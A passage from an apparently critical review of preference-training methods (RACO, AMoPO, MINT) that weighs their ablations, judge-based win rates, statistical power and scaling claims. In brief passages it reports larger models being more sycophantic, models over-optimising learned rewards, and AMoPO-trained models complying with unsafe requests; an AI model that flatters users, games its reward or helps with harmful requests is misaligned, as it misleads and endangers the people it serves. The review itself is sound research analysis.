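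Chen and colleagues prefer these margins for their ablations because they consider margins more deterministic and objective than a judge's verdict on generated text. Margins do avoid the randomness of sampling and judging, but they compare two texts that the policy didn't write. A policy can rank the shorter text first and still write long summaries. In Meng and colleagues' test of SimPO's target margin, for example, ranking accuracy kept rising after the win rate had started to fall.

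### The version of AMoPO in these experiments

Chen and colleagues list AMoPO as accepting user-set weights and ran it at the same settings as the other methods. Their version must therefore have dropped or overridden the adaptive rule, but they don't describe the change.

Other parts of the method probably changed too. AMoPO's prompts contain a score for each dimension, but the Reddit pairs, as Chen and colleagues describe them, have only preference labels. The loss as printed uses a single winner per pair, so changing the weights would have had little effect, yet the AMoPO models' results clearly shifted in line with the weights. Each dimension therefore probably had its own winner, as in DPO loss weighting.

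The paper gives no $\beta$ for AMoPO either. Unless otherwise specified, all methods used the default DPO settings of TRL, a standard training library. A $\beta$ that suits DPO's summed log-probabilities would be much too small for AMoPO's averages, so the policy would learn slowly. Chen and colleagues chose RACO's correction constant $c$ separately for each model family but report no similar tuning for the two baselines.

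The comparison is therefore best read as a test of a reference-free weighted sum with user-set weights. It provides little evidence about AMoPO's adaptive rule, but that rule would probably not have done better here, because it keeps the average weights close to equal and does not adjust for conflict between dimensions.

### Judged answers on faithfulness and safety

Two other experiments did score text that the models wrote, which makes them stronger evidence. The first tested summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original post, which can conflict because a polished summary may add inferences that the post doesn't support. The trained models summarised 2,000 test posts. A small model built on GPT-2 scored the summaries for quality, and another built on BART scored them for faithfulness. RACO again had the better front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the clearest advantage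 at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

The second experiment used BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, after fine-tuning the base versions to answer questions. A reward model from the dataset's project scored helpfulness, and a matching cost model scored harm.

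RACO achieved better trade-offs between the two dimensions on all four models. On the Qwen base model and the Gemma instruction-tuned model, only RACO consistently avoided improving one dimension at the expense of the other. The scorers and the training labels come from the same project, so they may reflect the same standard for a good answer, but this applies equally to all three methods.

The paper also shows a few answers side by side. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, AMoPO's models complied with two unsafe requests, while RACO's refused one and redirected the other to a safer subject. The authors chose these examples, so they only illustrate the difference. When a user asked a harmless question about having accidentally kicked a classmate, RACO models with harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8 both advised an apology and differed mainly in tone.

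### Why some of RACO's win rates are below 50%

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 choose between RACO's answers and each baseline's. Across the four models and two baselines, RACO won an average of 61.6% of the comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and 56.2% when the weights were equal. All eight win rates were above 50% at the 0.8 weight, but three were below 50% at equal weights, two of them on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.2, RACO's win rates ranged from 43.4% to 78.9%.

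The paper attributes the low values to the judge's instructions, which are to consider both dimensions but put harmlessness first. When harmlessness has most of the weight, RACO's models are slightly less harmless than some rivals and much more helpful, but the judge gives them limited credit for the helpfulness.

This explanation is plausible, but it casts doubt on RACO's best results. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the user mainly wants helpfulness, but the judge still prioritizes harmlessness. A method that doesn't fully follow the user's weights will do well under that judge. At 0.2, where the user and the judge both prioritize harmlessness, RACO's lead disappears in several comparisons. A judge whose instructions changed with the weights would give a fairer comparison.

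The number of prompts was probably also small. Every percentage is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/166, which suggests 166 verdicts, or 83 prompts with each pair judged twice or ties counted as half a win. The standard error is about 3.9 points with 166 independent verdicts and about 5.5 with 83. Of the sixteen win rates at weights of 0.5 and 0.8, eight are at least 59%, so RACO has a real advantage under this judge for some models. The other eight lie between 47% and 55%, too close to a tie to show a winner.

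### Does the gain come from correcting the gradients?

With two dimensions, some weighted sum could take the same step as RACO at every point in training. In the earlier two-parameter example, a weighted sum with weights of 57% and 43% does so if its learning rate is 40% higher than RACO's.

If RACO's front lies outside that of DPO loss weighting, there are two likely reasons apart from chance. RACO's effective weights change from batch to batch, which fixed weights can't imitate, and its steps are longer when the gradients agree and shorter when they conflict. A higher learning rate might give the weighted sum some of the benefit of RACO's step lengths, although optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, reduce the effect of step length.

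The ablations don't settle whether the trained models balance conflicting dimensions. Strengthening the correction with a larger $c$ modestly improved the quality margin but made the summaries wordier. Clipping improved the trade-off most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and mattered little at equal weights, which is consistent with the theory that it prevents overcorrection. But both ablations used held-out margins, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or separate learning rates for the baselines.

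Even so, RACO did better than DPO loss weighting on two summary tasks and a safety task, across several models. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. But careful tuning of the weighted sum might reduce or eliminate the lead, because Xin and colleagues found that such tuning removed the apparent advantage of similar methods in translation.

### MINT's results

Tu and colleagues compared MINT, which ranks candidate answers by their weaker dimension, only with the models it started from and with human replies. On 406 held-out turns of emotional-support conversations, MINT scored 0.72 for progress on the task and 0.71 for emotional quality, up from 0.53 and 0.47 for the fine-tuned model it started from. The average gap between the two scores on a turn fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Both scores rose, so the better balance didn't come from lowering the stronger one.

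Tu and colleagues then tested the models in whole conversations with a simulated partner. The table gives the average of each turn's lower score.

| Test | Compared with | Comparison model | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, single replies | Fine-tuned model | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Price negotiation, single replies | Base model | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Emotional support, ten turns | Fine-tuned model | 0.15 | 0.29 |
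| Emotional support, ten turns | Base model | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Price negotiation, eight turns | Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Over whole support conversations, the fine-tuned model did much worse than its base model. MINT recovered most of that loss but did not outperform the base model, so much of its gain there came from repairing damage done by fine-tuning.

Tu and colleagues argue that the averages hide MINT's early advantage. In the support conversations, MINT led the base model by 0.33 on the first turn, but the base model caught up by the fifth. In negotiation, MINT's first-turn lead of 0.08 almost disappeared over eight turns. They conclude that MINT helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is, and for as long as it stays unbalanced. The results fit this, though they come from only two kinds of conversation.

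The judge model is a weak point because it also chose the training pairs, so MINT could have learned what this judge rewards as well as how to balance the two dimensions. People might also rate the replies differently. The judge rated the human support workers' replies as less balanced than MINT's, and it gave human sellers only 0.28 for task progress, far below its scores for both models.

The experiments also don't show MINT's central claim, that ranking by the weaker score is better than ranking by the sum. Tu and colleagues report no model trained on pairs selected by the sum. They had saved every candidate's scores so that they could form pairs under any rule without rerunning the judge. This comparison would therefore have needed only one more training run in each domain.

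## Do the gains hold as models get larger?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using AMoPO, and conclude that the results show its "scaling ability". This could mean that larger trained models score higher, that AMoPO's lead over other methods grows with model size, or that its adaptive weights help larger models more. Higher scores alone would not be evidence in AMoPO's favor, because larger models tend to score higher with any training method.

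As the model grew from 7B to 14B to 32B, AMoPO's win rate rose from 58.5% to 63.9% to 69.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 64.4% to 73.4% to 92.0% on Arena-Hard. But all seven rival methods also scored higher at 14B than at 7B on both benchmarks. At 32B, Liu and colleagues report no results for the rival methods or for the model before preference training, so it is unclear how much AMoPO contributed to the 92.0%.

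### Does the lead over other methods grow?

AMoPO's lead over the best rival grew from 2.4 points at 7B to 4.9 at 14B on AlpacaEval 2, and from 0.2 to 2.2 on Arena-Hard. But the best rival changes with size. At 7B it is SimPO on both benchmarks, while at 14B it is controllable preference optimisation on AlpacaEval 2 and SPO on Arena-Hard. The leads over each rival separately, in percentage points, are more mixed:

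| Rival | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 7B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2.4 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| MODPO | 5.7 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Controllable preference optimisation | 6.5 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 16.8 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| DPO | 17.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| SPO | 17.3 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| ORPO | 45.4 | 45.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 |

From 7B to 14B, the method's lead on AlpacaEval 2 grew over two rivals and shrank over five. On Arena-Hard, it grew over four and shrank over three. The AlpacaEval 2 lead shrank most against DPO, SPO and Cal-DPO, which all scored below the untrained model at 7B but did much better at 14B.

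AMoPO's lead over SimPO, the method it extends, grew from the smaller model to the larger by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. The standard errors of these changes are about 3.5 and 4.2 points, larger than those of a single lead because each change depends on four win rates. The growth is 0.8 standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 on Arena-Hard, or about 1.5 when the two benchmarks are combined. This is weak evidence that the lead grew, and two model sizes are too few to show whether it would keep growing.

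Liu and colleagues argue that the lead is smaller at 7B because a smaller model understands the dimensions and scoring criteria less well. In one of their examples, the models were asked to correct a text containing "a huge affect on me". The 14B model fixed the error, while the 7B model left it in and added a confused note about it. In another, the 7B model was asked for a one-sentence summary of *The Shining* and invented a daughter who becomes a talking psychic dog.

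These answers show that the 14B model is better, but not that it gets more from AMoPO's prompts. Showing that would require comparing them with answers from SimPO models of both sizes to the same requests. A more direct check would be to ask each AMoPO model for an answer that scores 1 and then for one that scores 4. If larger models understand the criteria better, the gap in quality between the two answers should widen with size.

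### Do the adaptive weights help larger models more?

Liu and colleagues compared their adaptive weights with fixed ones on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the score with fixed weights, the score with adaptive weights, and the change.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6 → 58.5 (+0.9) | 65.2 → 64.4 (−0.8) | 8.44 → 8.63 (+0.19) |
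| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.6 → 63.9 (+0.3) | 72.8 → 73.4 (+0.6) | 8.97 → 9.0 (+0.03) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.3 → 69.3 (+4.0) | 88.4 → 92.0 (+3.6) | 9.1 → 9.3 (+0.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.1 → 55.0 (+7.9) | 43.6 → 56.2 (+12.6) | 8.22 → 8.42 (+0.20) |

The reported gains for the three Qwen models average 1.73 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.13 on Arena-Hard. Most of that comes from the 32B model; without it, the averages are 0.6 and −0.1.

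At 7B and 14B, every change in win rate is less than half a standard error. The 32B gains are about 1.7 standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 on Arena-Hard, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain both. The adaptive version's answers were also about 1% shorter on both benchmarks, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

Variation between training runs is harder to rule out because Liu and colleagues report only one run of each version. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) repeated DPO training on a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and tested it on GSM8K. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across one set of five runs and 0.6 points across another set of three. If win rates in chat varied by 2 points from run to run, each 32B gain would be about one standard error.

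It is also unclear why the fixed version uses four weights, 1:1:1:1, for three dimensions. If only that version had a fourth prompt, the versions being compared would differ in their prompts as well as their weights.

AMoPO's formula also gives no reason to expect a larger effect in larger models. The weights depend on the mean $\mu$ and variance of the token probabilities. Because a probability $p$ lies between 0 and 1, $p^2$ is never larger than $p$, so the variance can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$. The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.46 when the mean is 0.7, and at most 0.30 when the mean is 0.9. Larger models usually predict text better. As their mean probabilities approach 1 under every prompt, the means get closer together and the random draws vary less. The adaptive weights should then become more equal and the results should move closer to those of fixed weights, but at 32B the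 results moved further apart.

### Why did Llama gain so much?

Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as the smallest Qwen model, but it gained far more from adaptive weights. Its gains are about three standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 and four on Arena-Hard. Even if results varied by 2 points between runs, the gains would be about two and three standard errors.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights help more when a model starts out weaker. Before preference training, Llama scored 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.4% on Arena-Hard, while Qwen 7B scored 45.2% and 52.2%. Yet they also suggest that the loss on Arena-Hard at 7B occurred because a less able model may not find the best direction to develop in, and that the gains at 32B occurred because a larger model can.

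These explanations imply opposite patterns, and neither fits all the results. If weaker models gain more, Qwen 7B should have gained the most of the three Qwen models and the 32B model the least, but the 32B model gained the most. If more capable models gain more, Llama should have gained no more than Qwen 7B, but on AlpacaEval 2 it gained almost nine times as much. Liu and colleagues also mention a lack of room for improvement, but that doesn't fit the Qwen results. The 32B model won 88.4% of its Arena-Hard comparisons with fixed weights and still gained 3.6 points, while the 7B model had more room to improve, at 65.2%, and lost 0.8 points.

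Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of starting strength. Within the Qwen family, the two presumably rise together. Qwen 7B and Llama 8B are nearly the same size, but they differ in both family and starting strength. Both effects could exist, with weakness mattering more in Llama and size mattering more in Qwen, but almost any pattern of results would fit that explanation.

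A poor run with fixed weights could also have widened Llama's gap. Fixed-weight training improved Qwen 7B by 12.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.0 on Arena-Hard, but Llama by only 6.6 and 10.2, although Llama had more room to improve. Repeating the fixed-weight run would show whether those scores were typical.

The comparison also depends on how gains are measured, because each further percentage point is harder to win near 100%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate $p$ corresponds to a reward lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Measured by reward lead, the 32B model gains 0.41 on Arena-Hard and Llama gains 0.51, so the two gains are much closer than they are in percentage points (3.6 and 12.6). On AlpacaEval 2, the 32B model gains 0.18 and Llama gains 0.32.

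### Smaller models over-optimise sooner

Older experiments give a more general reason why preference training might work better in larger models. Over-optimisation happens when further training improves the score that a method optimises but makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in training with reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. For reinforcement learning, they related the gold score to the policy's distance from its starting point:

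$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$. With invented values of $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55. Raising $b$ to 0.15 moves it to about 7, so the policy can change much less before its answers get worse.

Methods without a reward model have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. The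 formula from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model at the same settings, and its answers began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. But when $\beta$ allowed a lot of drift, it also over-optimised, and most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch.

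Rafailov and colleagues also found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1B model than in the two larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the preferred answers, such as length.

All three methods in that study use a reference model, so the results don't show what happens without one. AMoPO has no $\beta$ that penalises drift, and a learning rate that suits a 14B model may push a 7B model past its peak performance. If that happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores would rise with size even if larger models understood the dimensions no better. The same problem could explain why DPO lowered the 7B model's AlpacaEval 2 score but did much better at 14B. The published settings don't include the learning rate for each size, so they can't be used to confirm this.

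### Do different dimensions change with size in the same way?

A balance between preferences that works at one model size may not work at another if some preferences become easier to train and others harder. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) surveys earlier findings and shows that whether results improve or worsen with size depends on what researchers measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced the capabilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved zero-shot test results for models with 13 and 52 billion. In other research, larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

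A larger model can do better than a smaller one from the same family on one measure and worse on another. From the 7B to the 72B version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, a measure of language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while a measure of visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

Canale also ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. It measured the training compute $B$ needed to bring a model of size $N$ to a fixed target and fitted $B=aN^{\alpha}$ separately for each property. For correcting false answers, $\alpha$ was −0.05, so a model ten times as large needed about 0.9 times the compute. For correcting risky dispositions that a model stated about itself, $\alpha$ was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times the compute. The estimate for sycophancy was 0.89, but Canale treats that result as undetermined.

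If the same held when training on several dimensions at once, equal weights would leave the risky dispositions further behind as models grew. Canale's pilot doesn't test this, because it trained on one property at a time, with low-rank fine-tuning and questions with two possible answers. The fitted exponents may not hold for larger models, because the slopes rose towards 1 at the upper end of the range.

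### Does the ranking of losses change with size?

Whether SimPO or DPO works better may depend on model size. Li trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on preference pairs built from the models' own answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model size | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 26.1 | −7.9 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 49.1 | 38.7 | −10.4 |
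| 3B | 10.7 | 14.4 | 6.9 | −7.5 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 83.9 | 85.8 | +2.0 |

SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at the first three sizes and the best at 7B. Li attributes this reversal to size. But the 7B result is effectively from a single run, because a software fault gave every random seed the same data order. With 1,319 test problems, SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is about 1.4 standard errors, so it is clearer that SimPO closed its large deficit than that it took the lead.

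SimPO's settings were also unusual. Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, which set a target gap of 5 between the winner's and loser's average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues' recommended settings require a gap of at most 0.75. With Li's settings, SimPO gave pairs that the policy already ranked correctly almost as much weight as the others. Its poor results in small models may therefore be due to the settings as much as the loss.

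Part of the reversal comes from formatting, because the main score counted only answers in the required format. At 7B, SimPO beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning by 9.4 points on that score. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, SimPO scored about 80.9% and fine-tuning about 80.3%. The drop at 3B is also mostly a formatting problem, since the untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under the flexible rule.

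Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but only a small adapter for the 7B model. At 3B, using the adapter instead of full training made little difference, which Li takes as evidence that size caused the reversal. But formatting errors dominated the 3B scores, which weakens this evidence.

Leaving out the reference model didn't have a consistent effect even at a single model size. Li compared 20 preference losses at 1.5B parameters, with five runs each. Of the losses that use no reference model, ORPO ranked first overall, contrastive preference optimisation sixth and SimPO last.

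In Liu and colleagues' results, by contrast, SimPO's lead over DPO shrank between 7B and 14B, from 14.6 points to 2.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 7.8 to 1.0 on Arena-Hard. The two studies used different tasks, model sizes and settings, so they don't contradict each other, but together they give little reason to expect reference-free losses to improve steadily relative to DPO as models grow.

### RACO at larger sizes

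Chen and colleagues tested RACO only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the safety experiments, they chose the largest Gemma 3 model below 10 billion. RACO had the better Pareto fronts at both sizes, but the 8B model was a Llama and the 4B models were Qwen and Gemma, so size and model family changed together.

RACO's advantage could shrink in larger models, because a larger network should come closer to setting the margin on each preference pair independently. Correcting the gradients would then recover fewer missed improvements. Comparing RACO with DPO loss weighting on several sizes of one model family would test this.

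### What a test of scaling would need

A test of AMoPO's scaling should use one model family, so that differences in pretraining and earlier tuning aren't mistaken for effects of size. Canale recommends at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100. Four sizes would be a reasonable minimum for AMoPO, because training a 72B model several times takes a lot of computation. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, including 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B, though its architecture and pretraining settings also vary somewhat with size.

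At each size, the team would need to score the model before preference training and then train five versions:

- DPO with length normalisation
- SimPO
- AMoPO with fixed weights
- AMoPO with random weights of the same spread, to separate the effect of noise from that of confidence
- AMoPO with its adaptive weights

Each version needs its learning rate and loss settings tuned separately at every model size, using prompts that don't appear in the final test. Otherwise, a growing lead might only mean that the other versions' settings suit small models better than large ones. All versions should also receive the same prompt during testing.

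Repeated runs matter as much as the number of sizes. Suppose scores vary by 2 points from run to run, and the team trains SimPO and AMoPO five times at each of the four sizes. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard error of the growth in the lead would be about 1.1 points per doubling of model size. Growth of 2.9 points, as between 7B and 14B in Liu and colleagues' results, would be easy to detect. With one run per size, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the same growth would be borderline. The team should also confirm that changing the seed changes the data order, given the fault that Li found.

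The team could separate the effect of model size from that of starting strength by running preference training on models of one size, starting from checkpoints with different amounts of instruction tuning. The benefit of adaptive weights should shrink as the checkpoints improve if the weights mainly help weak models. If they mainly help large models, the benefit should stay about the same across checkpoints and grow with model size.

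The full design takes 100 final runs, not counting the searches for settings. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 H100 hours in total, but they were short and none used a model above 7B. Most of the compute for testing AMoPO would go to the 32B runs. Liu and colleagues report the largest Qwen gain from adaptive weights at that size.
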